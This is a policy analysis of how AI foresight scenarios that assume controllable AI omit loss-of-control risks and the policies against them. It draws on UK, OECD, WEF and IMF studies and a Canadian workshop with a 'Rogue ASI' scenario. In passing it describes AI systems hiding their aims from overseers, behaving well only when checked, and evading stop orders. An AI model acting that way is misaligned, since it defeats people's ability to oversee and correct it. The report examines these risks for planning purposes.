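# Risks and policy options that disappear when foresight assumes controllable AI

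## What AI foresight is and what it means for AI to be controllable

Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures. Its purpose is to prepare decisions, not to predict which future will arrive. Forecasting, by contrast, projects past trends forward, perhaps in a high, a medium and a low version. According to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science's manual for British policymakers, a forecast rests on a fixed view of how the whole system works, so it becomes less reliable over long periods, when the system itself may change.

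Artificial intelligence is an obvious subject for foresight because nobody knows how capable AI systems will be in 2030, who will own them, how much work firms will hand to them, or whether people will be able to control them. Some foresight teams treat control as an open question and write futures for both answers. Others assume that people will have control and vary only other things, such as the speed of AI progress and the readiness of workers. To understand the consequences of that choice, readers need to know how a foresight study is made and what "control" can mean.

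### How a scenario study is built

Foresight teams work mainly with scenarios, each a coherent description of one possible future that planners use to test their plans. Sets of four or five are common.

A team begins with what the Government Office for Science calls the scoping question, which sets the boundary of the work. In the office's example, a team can study the future of the car, of transport or of mobility. If it chooses the car, it will probably miss changes in other ways of travelling. A wider question lets in more new ideas but takes more time and money, and a question that is too wide becomes unmanageable.

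To find the critical uncertainties, workshop participants then list everything they think is driving change, from politics to the environment, and chart each item by how much it matters for the policy and how certain its outcome is. Important items that look certain call for action now. The critical uncertainties are the important items with uncertain outcomes, and the team varies these across its scenarios. Whatever the team regards as settled stays the same in every scenario.

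Each critical uncertainty becomes a line between two opposite but plausible outcomes. For a project on how British society might change by 2050 as the country cuts its emissions, the office drew one line from low to high growth and technical progress, and another from low to high social cohesion and trust in institutions. The two lines cross to form four quadrants, each the starting point for a scenario. Participants describe what work, commuting, shopping and politics would be like in each quadrant. The team then names each scenario (one in this project was "Slow Lane Society") and writes it up as a story.

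Two lines are few for a subject like AI, but each extra line doubles the number of combinations. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office handled this in 2023, when it built its first set of AI scenarios with help from more than 70 experts. It had five critical uncertainties, including capability, safety and geopolitics. Treating each as a line with two ends gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed the inconsistent combinations, which left thirteen. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

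The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, faced a larger number still. It started from 25 factors, kept nine that were as independent of one another as it could manage, and treated each as a switch, on or off. Nine switches make 512 combinations. Each switch has a definition precise enough for an observer to tell which way it stands:

- One is on if AI agents can reliably plan and carry out well-bounded tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paid jobs. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps with little human direction.
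- Another is on if anyone can download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. That is a measure of compute, the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI.
- A further switch is on if one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

The researchers then discarded combinations they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they thought an AI arms race between the United States and China made little sense in a world where AI does not greatly speed up AI research, because governments would then be less likely to treat AI as a national security priority. They sorted the remaining combinations into about ten families and eventually published five scenarios in *The future of AI*. Most of this narrowing relied on judgement, and the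 researchers concede that people differ over what is plausible.

Once the scenarios are written, the team reads each one for opportunities and threats, then lists the threats as risks and uses them to suggest policies. The OECD, through which mostly wealthy democracies compare and coordinate their policies, presents its foresight work on AI this way in *AI's potential futures*, which lists ten benefits, ten risks and ten priorities for governments. One of the risks is that companies and countries in a race will put speed before safety. To address it, one of the priorities is for governments to agree on global safety standards that keep competition from leading to unsafe practices.

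The last step is the stress test, which checks how a plan performs in each scenario. In the Government Office for Science's version, the organisers form one group per scenario and give every group the same policy options. Each group treats its scenario as real and may not adjust it to help a policy the members like. The groups mark each option as robust, redundant or in need of modification, and the organisers compile the verdicts in a table. An option that works in every scenario can go ahead, and one that works in none goes back for revision. If an option works in only some scenarios, the planners can rework it or keep it as a contingency plan. The British environment ministry and the Environment Agency ran this exercise with four scenarios about wireless technology, to find ways of making networked environmental sensors more resilient to change. The test takes about two hours, and the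 office calls a single workshop rough and ready.

### Who makes these studies and who uses them

Governments both produce AI foresight and use it. The UK's Government Office for Science wrote its 2026 AI scenarios with the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI. The scenarios give British departments a common baseline. The OECD provides its member governments with methods as well as results. Its *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* contains a five-step procedure and 25 possible disruptions to try it on. Think tanks also write for policymakers, and they borrow from older traditions. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, cites RAND's defence researchers, Shell's energy scenarios and the social and economic pathways used by climate scientists as its models.

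Businesses also use foresight. The World Economic Forum, the foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting, published *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) to inform company strategy and investment, and consulted chief strategy officers for it. The foresight profession is international. For *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), the forum surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, whom it found through its own network and those of the OECD and the Dubai Future Foundation.

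According to the OECD's *Futures and Foresight*, foresight always serves some user and some purpose. A company deciding whom to hire and a ministry deciding what to regulate will therefore choose different uncertainties to examine, and both may choose well. The OECD adds that every public policy includes a stated or unstated notion of the context in which it will operate, so even officials who have never read a scenario study plan for some future.

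### Three meanings of "controllable"

People who call AI controllable may have any of three things in mind.

In the narrowest sense, an AI system is controllable if it does what its user intends. Someone asks an AI assistant to book the cheapest train that arrives before noon, and the assistant books that train. A system that pursues aims different from those its developers or users intend is misaligned. Misalignment can be mundane. The OECD gives the example of a system for reviewing job applications that learns from past hiring decisions and repeats their discrimination, though nobody asked for that. The problem may also grow as systems become more capable, because a developer who corrects a system by judging its answers needs to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. One of the Centre for Future Generations' nine switches, "scalable alignment", is on only if someone knows a method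 that robustly gives AI systems their developer's goals even where humans can no longer provide accurate feedback.

"Controllable" can also refer to oversight, which means that people or tools check an AI system's actions and can correct or stop it. For example, a shopkeeper who lets an agent reorder stock has oversight if they see each order before it goes out, can change 400 litres of milk to 40, and can switch the agent off. A system can be under oversight without doing what its user intends, and the reverse is also possible. An agent that badly misreads its instructions does no harm if the shopkeeper catches the order in time, while another could order exactly the right things for years without anyone being able to interrupt it. The Government Office for Science treats the two separately in its evidence on AI, under the headings "alignment" and "control".

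In the widest sense, AI is controllable if society can control the combined effect of many systems. For example, navigation apps give each driver the fastest route, and any driver can ignore the advice or close the app. A quiet street between two main roads can still fill with through traffic that no driver or app developer intended. Residents retain some control as long as they can get the council to close the street. If they could not, the traffic would be out of control even though every app was under control.

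*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they are not trying to use it. For example, people can reliably buy coffee because many workers grow, ship and brew it, and because the buyers have money, mainly from doing useful work themselves. If AI systems did most of that work, money would by default stop flowing mainly to workers. A state that relied on taxes from AI profits would also have little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

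This argument applies even if every AI system does what its owner wants and every owner has a working off switch. An owner who used the switch would lose ground to competitors who did not, and stopping one system would leave the combined effect of the others in place. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods of aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient. Whether events will take this course is open to dispute, but it is logically possible even when intent and oversight both hold, so society's hold needs separate attention. The word "aligned" can obscure this distinction, because Kulveit and colleagues also apply it to an economy or a state that gives people what they want. Here, "controllable AI" without a qualifier refers to intent and oversight, meaning AI that does what its users intend and that people can oversee, correct and stop.

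### Which risk depends on which meaning

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop one or more AI systems. The Government Office for Science says this could happen through misaligned systems that actively cause harm, malfunctions in systems that run critical infrastructure, or people gradually handing decisions to AI. Each of these three risks involves a different part of what "controllable" means.

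AI becomes an actor in its own right when a system pursues aims that nobody gave it and people fail to stop it. Both conditions are necessary. A misaligned system that its operators can catch and switch off is a defect to repair, and a system that pursues only its user's aims is not acting on its own. However, alignment and oversight are not fully independent safeguards, because a capable misaligned system might hide its aims from the people who check it.

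Oversight can fail even when a system has no such aims. Software that balances a power grid may malfunction, and the engineers may notice too late or have no practical way to take over. The harm depends on whether people can step in, whatever the system was "trying" to do.

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. Whether it happens depends on society's control over AI as a whole. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as a risk that arises from many AI systems together, without a single agent or defining event behind it. Each system could therefore pass inspection on its own while people still lost influence.

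### Leaving control out

A foresight team may have ordinary reasons not to vary control. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, sets out four scenarios ranging from stalled to accelerated AI progress, as a baseline for later work on the consequences. The pace of progress is a large enough topic for one paper. Britain's health department assumed high AI capability when it adapted the government's AI scenarios to its own field, because it wanted to know how the health and care system would deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI would arrive. Teams that advise employers on hiring can reason in the same way about control. Their readers can't influence whether developers can make AI systems obey, and they have to decide about next year's recruits regardless.

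When a study doesn't consider whether AI will stay controllable, all its scenarios assume that it will, though it might not. This omission doesn't prove that the study is mistaken or show that the team believes AI will stay controllable. Whatever the reason for the omission, this report examines how it affects the risks a study lists and the policies it recommends.

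## How a fixed assumption removes scenarios, then risks, then policies

When a foresight team assumes that AI can be controlled, the ordinary steps of the scenario method exclude loss of control without the team ever deciding that it is unimportant. For example, a team advising a labour ministry on AI and jobs might vary two factors, the speed of AI progress and the readiness of workers.

1. The team does not vary control, so AI systems obey their users in all four quadrants.
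2. No scenario therefore contains a failure of control. In none of the four stories does, say, a payroll agent keep running after its operators order it to stop.
3. The team reads the stories for threats and finds unemployment, skill shortages and inequality. Loss of control does not make the list of risks.
4. The ministry tests policies against the scenarios. Nobody scores a policy by how well it prevents or contains loss of control, because no scenario calls for that.
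5. The ministry picks out its no-regret options, the measures worth taking in every scenario the study considers. A measure that helps only when control fails cannot be among them.

The British government's stress-test template, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), has one column for each scenario, so participants don't judge policies against a future that no scenario describes. Policy options can also come from the scenarios, since the Government Office for Science suggests asking participants for new policies that look beneficial in one or more of them.

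Someone might still bring in an idea from outside, such as a public inspectorate that checks whether companies can switch off their AI agents. But in all four scenarios the agents already switch off when told, so every group would mark the inspectorate redundant. The ministry's table would then make it look as if the idea had been tested fairly and found to be of no use.

Assuming that AI stays controllable can also put policies on the no-regret list that don't belong there. An option has to pass in every scenario to make the list, so removing a scenario can add options but never remove them. A tax break for firms that hand whole departments to AI agents might do well in all four of the ministry's scenarios and terribly in a fifth where agents stop obeying. The inspectorate might help only in that fifth scenario, so it would be a contingency plan even if the study included that scenario.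 By leaving the scenario out, the ministry loses both that contingency plan and a warning about the tax break.

Governments base their preparations on lists of scenarios. American emergency planners drew their Target Capabilities List from 15 National Planning Scenarios, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026). The paper also found that AI crises within one class of threat differ from each other about as much as they differ from crises in other classes, and concludes that the factors planners vary matter more than the threat labels.

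### Thirty combinations, five scenarios

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes an exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, where about thirty security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives worked through possible futures for AI in 2030. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The organisers varied how controllable AI was, so their results show what a study loses by holding that fixed.

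The scenarios combined three uncertainties. AI capability could follow five paths: a stall, a plateau, continued fast progress, acceleration to human level, or exponential growth to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people at most or all mental tasks. AI could be controllable, meaning users can reliably make it function as intended, or uncontrollable. Competition had three patterns: many leading developers, two rivals, or one developer far ahead. That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, and AI is uncontrollable in half of them.

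The organisers chose five scenarios, only one of which involves uncontrollable AI. They preferred extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them. They left out human-level AI because they saw it as a brief stage on the way to superintelligence. For weaker AI, they included only controllable versions, partly because control seems more feasible at that level. Another reason was that people will adopt controllable systems more widely, which makes misuse and systemic weakness more serious. They included controllable superintelligence, even though they think humans are highly unlikely to control it, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

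| Scenario for 2030 | Main risks | Main responses |
| - | - | - |
| AI Stall: AI barely better than in 2026, and more controllable | Misuse for cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation; cheap autonomous weapons; job losses | Adoption; skills and access to data and computing power; retraining and income support; defences against misuse; rules on autonomous weapons |
| Precarious Precipice: advanced AI short of human level, mostly controllable | Misuse; accidents in critical systems; arms races; gradual disempowerment; a sudden jump to superintelligence | Reliable AI in critical sectors; joint limits on adoption; monitoring of AI research; the ability to slow or pause development |
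| Hypercompetition: two or more controllable superintelligences | Catastrophic war between the powers that own them; tyranny | Agreements to avoid conflict; democratic state control of AI companies before they build superintelligence |
| Hyperpower: one controllable superintelligence | Permanent global tyranny | Checks and balances within companies and governments; international control |
| Rogue ASI: one or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Disempowerment or extinction of humanity | Global cooperation to prevent anyone from building it; detection and emergency shutdown |

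The stall scenario leads to advice about spreading AI and helping displaced workers, while the rogue scenario leads to a ban on building superintelligence. Because those scenarios differ in capability as well as control, a fairer comparison keeps superintelligence in both and changes only whether people can control it. If they can, the advice concerns who should own it and how to restrain the owner; otherwise, the advice is that nobody should build it.

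The workshop discussions are consistent with this. Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise seven of them (hypercompetition and hyperpower each had two versions) and list the policy recommendations from each. Only the list for rogue superintelligence includes alignment research. The closest recommendation from another group was the stall group's call for international cooperation on safety information and evaluation. A one-day workshop of thirty people is weak evidence, but this is the pattern to expect if people propose remedies only for the failures their scenario describes.

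Participants sometimes questioned what the organisers had told them to assume. In the discussion of superintelligences under company control, one person said that AI might outgrow human control so far that arguments about governance became moot. The group listed the widening gap between human and AI abilities as a risk, even though no scenario was based on it. But its recommendations dealt with monopolies, nationalisation and human decision-makers, and did not include alignment research.

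### What controllable scenarios still contain

The exercise's controllable scenarios are also dangerous, which complicates the argument. In hypercompetition, two governments with obedient superintelligences may fight a catastrophic war. In hyperpower, a small group may rule everyone else permanently, which is possible because its superintelligence obeys it. A study that assumed AI would be controllable but allowed for very capable systems could therefore recommend drastic measures, including state control of AI companies.

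The precipice scenario matters more for studies of the near future. In this scenario, AI beats people at many computer tasks but lacks a few abilities needed to match them at everything, and users can mostly control it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota still list gradual disempowerment as a risk, because controllability in this exercise means users' control over their own systems, and society may be unable to control the combined effect. The response is international limits on adoption, since a country that acted alone would fall behind its competitors.

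The same scenario includes the ability to slow or pause the development of human-level AI and superintelligence. Part of the reason for the pause is that the precipice world is one scientific advance away from AI that nobody may be able to control. The scenario ends before any loss of control, but a team that ruled out uncontrollable AI altogether would also have to remove this possibility, and with it part of the reason for the pause.

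### Deleting the uncontrollable cases

If an editor deleted the rogue scenario and kept the other four, several recommendations would lose all their support. These recommendations treat AI itself as the adversary, so they are unnecessary if AI stops when told. They include methods of detecting an emerging rogue superintelligence, kill switches for it, and international plans to isolate or destroy the data centre where it runs.

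Whether a ban on superintelligence still applies when a study assumes control depends on the ban's wording. One version in Cass-Beggs and da Mota would prevent anyone from creating superintelligence until there is sufficient evidence that people can control it. A study that assumes control treats this condition as already met, so the ban would never apply. Another version would last until a legitimate process finds that the systems pose a tolerable global risk. The risk of war and tyranny could keep that version in force even if every superintelligence obeyed its owner. Cass-Beggs and da Mota include an enforceable moratorium among their measures for controllable superintelligence.

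Other measures are harder to justify if AI is assumed to be controllable, but they still have other uses. Networks cut off from the internet would hinder a rogue AI, and they also hinder human hackers. Stockpiles and paper-based backups would help in many disasters. One participant compared them to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with baby carriages. The case for whistleblower protection, incident reporting and defences against engineered pathogens barely weakens, because human misuse is reason enough for them.

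Safety research also keeps some support. It is on the report's no-regret list, which covers options that are useful in most or all scenarios. One argument for it is commercial, since businesses and consumers trust reliable systems, while a serious accident could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power in the United States. This argument holds even without the scenarios in which AI is uncontrollable. But it supports research that makes today's products dependable, and gives much less reason to study how people could control a system more capable than they are.

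The editor could go further and make the precipice scenario wholly controllable. In the current version, agents that are not fully reliable work in defence, finance and air traffic control, where an accident could have global effects. Without the risk of such accidents, limits on AI in critical infrastructure lose their main justification. Limits on the overall automation of society disappear only if the study also assumes that people will keep control of the combined effect of many systems. If the study has no superintelligence scenarios either, the remaining policies are close to those advised for the stall: adoption, skills, retraining, income support and protection against misuse.

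Planners usually carry out no-regret measures first and only prepare the riskier ones. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think AI may advance too suddenly for that, and want governments to start on both kinds at once. They call the cost relatively modest given the stakes but don't estimate it.

### The value of the next unit of spending

A short calculation shows why a measure against loss of control looks worthless in a study that rules out loss of control. Let *s* be the amount spent on prevention, *p*(*s*) the chance of disaster after that spending, and *D* the damage a disaster would do, in money. The expected total cost is *p*(*s*)·*D* + *s*. If one more unit of spending changes the chance by *p*′(*s*), which is negative when the money helps, the net value of that unit is

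−*p*′(*s*)·*D* − 1.

The first term is the average damage avoided by spending one more unit, and the 1 is the cost of that unit. Spending breaks even when the two are equal. If a study fixes *p* at zero, spending cannot change it, so *p*′(*s*) is zero and the next unit has a net value of −1. Fixing *p* at 100% gives the same result, so someone who thinks disaster is certain has no more reason to pay for prevention than someone who thinks it is impossible.

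In an invented example, a disaster would cause $10 trillion in damage and the proposed research would cost $1 billion. The spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of disaster by 0.01 percentage points (1 billion ÷ 10 trillion = 0.0001), such as from 1% to 0.99%. A cut of 0.05 points would avoid $5 billion in expected damage, for a net gain of $4 billion, while a cut of 0.002 points would avoid only $200 million, for a net loss of $800 million. A study that assumes control leaves no chance of disaster to reduce, so it counts the full $1 billion as a loss however good the research is.

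In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to human welfare instead of money. In his model, society should keep spending until the consumption it gives up is worth as much as the reduction in extinction risk, valued by the remaining lives at stake. Spending can remove at most a share of the initial risk, so if that risk is zero, spending has no benefit.

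Spending nothing can also be the right choice when the risk is real. Jones multiplies the effectiveness of spending by what people would pay to remove the avoidable part of the risk, and finds that a government should spend nothing if the product is below 1. With middling effectiveness, the product is about 3 for a starting risk of 1% and 0.3 for a starting risk of 0.1%. Across 10 million random combinations of assumptions, spending nothing is best in a third, though spending at least 1% of GDP a year is best in nearly two-thirds. A government that spends nothing after such a calculation has at least compared the size of the risk with the effectiveness of the remedy, which a study that assumes control has not done.

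Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this ceiling to oversight of AI agents. In the invented example, a 1% chance of disaster gives an expected loss of 100 billion and a ceiling of about 37 billion, but if the chance is zero, the ceiling is also zero.

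### Where these sums mislead

Nobody knows *p*. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about loss of control because they disagree about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. Some think a catastrophe is implausible because they expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report still warns that managing the risk could take substantial preparation.

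The formula also requires an estimate of how far a given policy would change *p*, which is harder to estimate than *p* itself. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a 12-month pause in AI development. The pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, from 25% to 10.1%, or from 5% to 1.9%, depending on the starting point. With the invented damage of 10 trillion, it would be worth 3.5 trillion, about 1.5 trillion or 310 billion. If it cost 1 trillion in delayed benefits, it would be worthwhile at the two higher starting points but not at the lowest. These results depend on the assumption that the pause removes the same proportion of the underlying hazard each time, a proportion nobody has measured.

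*D* causes the opposite problem, because it can be large enough to determine the result by itself. Suppose an analyst counts the people who would never be born after an extinction, which makes the damage a thousand times larger. The billion then breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.00001 percentage points, which is far too small to check. With no limit on *D*, any measure with any chance of helping is worth any price. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this reasoning would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments can't base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Even with more modest assumptions, Growiec and Prettner find in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) that a sceptic's low estimate of the risk would justify giving up at least a tenth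 of consumption every year.

These difficulties are good reasons to distrust any single figure, but they don't justify entering zero, which is itself a very confident estimate.

### How the assumption can undermine itself

Whether people can control AI depends partly on what governments do about it, so a study that assumes control may recommend dropping the policies that would secure it. In another invented case, a 10 billion dollar safety programme keeps the chance of a 10 trillion dollar disaster at 0.1%; without it, the chance would be 1%. A foresight team rounds 0.1% down to zero and writes scenarios in which control never fails. The programme makes no difference in any of these scenarios, so the government cancels it. Cancelling it saves 10 billion dollars but raises the expected damage from 10 billion to 100 billion.

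In the Ottawa report, a controllable future depends on major breakthroughs in detecting AI systems that scheme or pursue unintended aims, and on effective ways to contain and deactivate such systems. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think controllable superintelligence by 2030 is unrealistic, partly because investment in that research is low. They say governments could encourage more investment through standards, transparency requirements, liability rules and public funding. Even in the hypercompetition scenario, control requires constant vigilance. Uncontrollable superintelligence remains easier to build than the controllable kind, and one of the first uses of a controlled system is to prevent others from creating an uncontrolled one.

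Developers might solve the problem without public programmes, because customers prefer products that work. In the stall scenario, AI becomes more reliable because competition rewards dependable systems. If markets always worked this way, cancelling public programmes would do little harm. In the rogue scenario, though, cautious companies lose the race to companies that cut corners. Which scenario is more realistic probably depends on which faults buyers can see. They will notice an assistant that keeps booking the wrong train but may miss a system that behaves well only while someone is checking.

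Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* advises planners to look for assumptions that are both "load-bearing", meaning the plan fails without them, and vulnerable to events. Such assumptions are often unstated. RAND's 2002 summary of the book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, notes that unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

Once planners have found such an assumption, they can take shaping actions to make it more likely to hold and hedging actions to prepare for its failure. In Dewar's example, a dinner date depends on an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow the neighbour's is a hedging action. If the assumption is that AI will be controllable, safety research would be a shaping action and an emergency shutdown plan would be a hedging action. If a team never writes the assumption down, nothing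 prompts it to propose either kind of action.

Dewar gives a military case in which writing down an assumption changed the plan. In 1987, planners applying the method found that a proposed American doctrine rested on the unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. This was reasonable but not guaranteed. The military kept the assumption and changed the doctrine to address the importance of maintaining the lead. A study of AI and jobs could likewise keep its four scenarios in which AI is controllable and add a page on what would have to happen for it to stay that way.

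A study that assumes AI will be controllable could also list signs that the assumption is failing, which Dewar calls signposts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends similar triggers for AI plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and warns against building plans around comfortable futures that merely seem probable. Its examples track capability, so a study that assumes control would need other signposts, such as an agent evading an order to stop.

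For readers who cannot influence control of AI, such as employers planning next year's hiring, *p*′(*s*) is close to zero and leaving it out does no harm. A small country might reason the same way. A Canadian policy paper from RAS-NSA (2026), which cites the Ottawa exercise, rejects as backwards the objection that Canada need not plan for human-level AI because it will not build any. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that if the leading AI powers refuse to cooperate for now, other governments can lay the foundations of agreements that those powers could join later.

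## What remains: adoption, reskilling and income support

*Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, a World Economic Forum study, varies how fast AI advances and how ready workers are for it, the same two factors as in the earlier example of an invented labour ministry. AI's capability and autonomy grow either exponentially or incrementally, and AI skills are either widespread among workers or scarce, which gives four scenarios for 2030.

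| Scenario | AI progress | AI skills | What happens to work | Top risk closest to a loss of control |
| - | - | - | - | - |
| Supercharged Progress | Exponential | Widespread | Many occupations vanish and new ones grow quickly | "Weakening control over AI agents" |
| The Age of Displacement | Exponential | Scarce | Mass unemployment; technology does more than half of all tasks | Over-reliance on agents and lack of oversight |
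| Co-Pilot Economy | Incremental | Widespread | People work alongside AI tools; over 40% of skills change | Over-reliance that weakens human judgement |
| Stalled Progress | Incremental | Scarce | Routine jobs go; skilled trades gain value | None |

The Forum clearly considered control of AI. In Supercharged Progress, individual workers each oversee hundreds of "digital employees", and AI grows more complex faster than companies and governments can adapt. In The Age of Displacement, automation costs much less than retraining, so companies automate the work they can't find staff for. Some leave decisions entirely to AI agents, with little or no human oversight. Governments that try to restrict this cannot sustain the restrictions because of competition.

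In both stories, though, control weakens because organisations cannot keep up or cannot hire. None of the four scenarios describes an AI system that works against a competent operator, so the remedies are managerial. For The Age of Displacement, the Forum advises companies to create human roles and decision procedures that secure oversight of critical processes, and to use several AI suppliers. For Supercharged Progress, where weakening control is a top risk, it recommends investing in AI governance. It also recommends redesigning the business around networks of agents and "high-autonomy processes", which would give people more to control.

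### The nine no-regret strategies

After the advice for each scenario, the Forum lists nine no-regret strategies for businesses. They fall into five groups:

- Three spread the use of AI. Companies should start with small experiments and scale up what works, invest in human-AI collaboration and agentic workflows, and find partners who can supply expertise and ideas for using AI.
- Three concern skills. Companies should develop technology and talent together, anticipate which skills they will need, and form teams in which older workers learn about AI from younger ones.
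- One concerns infrastructure, in the form of reliable data and rules for managing it.
- One concerns culture and trust. It includes ethical guardrails, transparency and accountability.
- One is a planning reminder that AI will affect occupations, tasks and markets at different speeds.

None of the nine mentions human oversight of AI agents or a way to stop them. The ethical guardrails come closest, and the advice to start with the lowest-risk problems would limit the damage from early mistakes. But the call for agentic workflows omits the warning about weakening control.

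Oversight could easily have qualified for the list. It would address a top risk in three of the four scenarios. In the fourth, Stalled Progress, AI applications are brittle, so someone would need to check their output. The Forum publishes no scores that would explain why oversight was left out. Perhaps the strategy officers it consulted considered oversight an obvious part of using AI well.

The paper has other gaps because it is written for companies, which cannot set unemployment benefits, run a national research programme or forbid their competitors to build more capable AI. But a company can decide who checks its agents and who may switch them off.

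### Advice from a government, an economic institution and two consultancies

Canada's national strategy, AI for All, published in June 2026, aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). The government promises AI training for everyone, help for small businesses, a public supercomputer, and access to "trusted AI agents" for every post-secondary student. The strategy also expands the Canadian AI Safety Institute's capacity to evaluate AI models. The Ottawa exercise led to similar advice for its stall scenario.

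*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes the two scenarios from an International Monetary Fund workshop held in December 2025. Both assume that AI capability advances rapidly over five years. In one, regulation, infrastructure and organisational habits slow adoption. In the other, adoption accelerates out of control and many people lose their jobs early. The main lessons concern taxes and social spending, central banks' tools, financial supervision, and competition and the spread of AI.

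The IMF's analysis treats existential risk as something that could move interest rates. Investors who expect either explosive growth or a catastrophe may push up real interest rates before either happens, which makes government debt more expensive. This is useful for a finance ministry to know, but it would help the ministry prepare only for investors' fear of a catastrophe. None of the four lessons would make the catastrophe itself less likely.

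Consultancies offer less to compare. EY describes four futures for 2030: Growth, Transform, Constraint and Collapse. They differ in technology, regulation and market power, and even in Collapse, one dominant entity gains power through AI. EY's *Unlocking Possibilities* lists "AI safety and control" among the risks, but none of the four futures is defined by whether people keep control. Most of the advice in EY's *Four Futures of AI* concerns adoption. In Growth, firms do well through effective agents, reliable data and better workflows. In Constraint, errors and liability slow everyone down, and firms that can prove their systems are reliable have the advantage, which gives them a commercial reason to invest in safety. For public bodies, EY's *Will government shape AI's future — or will AI shape government?* warns that governance and staff capability must keep pace with adoption, but adds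 that its scenarios are not policy recommendations. PwC's *Envisioning three tomorrows* (2025) varies AI deployment and the response to climate change, and projects economic growth in 2035 without recommending policies.

The table sorts the main recommendations of the Forum, Canada and the IMF workshop by aim. The last column gives the OECD's 2024 priorities for contrast.

| Aim | World Economic Forum | Prime Minister of Canada | Barhoumi and colleagues | OECD |
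| - | - | - | - | - |
| Adoption | Experiments, agentic workflows, partnerships | 60% adoption by 2034; help for small firms; agents for students | Support for the spread of AI | Incentives for uses such as healthcare and climate |
| Skills | Training, talent planning, mixed-age teams | AI literacy; upskilling; up to 90,000 jobs and placements for young people | – | Reskilling and lifelong learning |
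| Income support | – | – | Stronger social spending and tax systems | – |
| Infrastructure | Data systems and standards | Public supercomputer; Canadian cloud services | – | Digital public goods |
| Safety | Ethical guardrails, transparency | Model evaluations; privacy and online safety laws | Supervision of new financial risks | Safety research, risk management, disclosure, liability, global safety standards |
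| Limits | – | Protection against practices such as deepfakes | – | Bans on "red line" uses |

Every column includes adoption, and all but the IMF's include skills. Canada's model evaluations are the clearest exception to the pattern in the first three columns, since evaluators might discover that a system is hard to control. None of the proposals in the table would limit the building of more capable AI, since the OECD's red lines and Canada's protections apply to particular uses.

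A handful of documents chosen to cover different kinds of author can't represent AI policy as a whole. Other governments weigh their aims differently. The Australian Government's *Australia's plan for AI*, for instance, makes keeping people safe one of its three aims, alongside capturing the opportunity and spreading the benefits.

### What a wider question lets in

The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (November 2024) started from the future of AI in general. Its ten priority risks include misaligned AI systems and incidents in critical systems, such as a failure of the water or electricity supply. Preparing the workforce is one of its ten policy priorities, which also include red lines for AI and investment in safety research.

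More than 65 experts took part. According to the OECD's record of their meeting in June 2024, they had used research, discussion and a survey to identify 38 risks and 66 policy options. The report then selected ten of each. The experts included misaligned systems in their list of risks, but they disagreed about loss of control. Some wanted to study how people might struggle to control AI with human-level abilities. Others thought the subject already received too much attention, and one suggested starting with the risks that had the best evidence. The organisers proposed presenting both sides to policymakers.

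The OECD and the Forum differed in more than their scenario axes. The OECD consulted AI specialists, and one of the group's leaders, Stuart Russell, directs a research centre on AI compatible with human interests. The Forum consulted strategy officers about jobs. Either the choice of experts or the focus on jobs could account for much of the gap between the two lists, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the axes.

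The OECD's later paper on AI trajectories is narrower. Hobbs and colleagues rate AI in each scenario on nine abilities, from language to handling physical objects, and add eight variants, such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". The variants differ in capability but not in whether people can correct or stop the systems.

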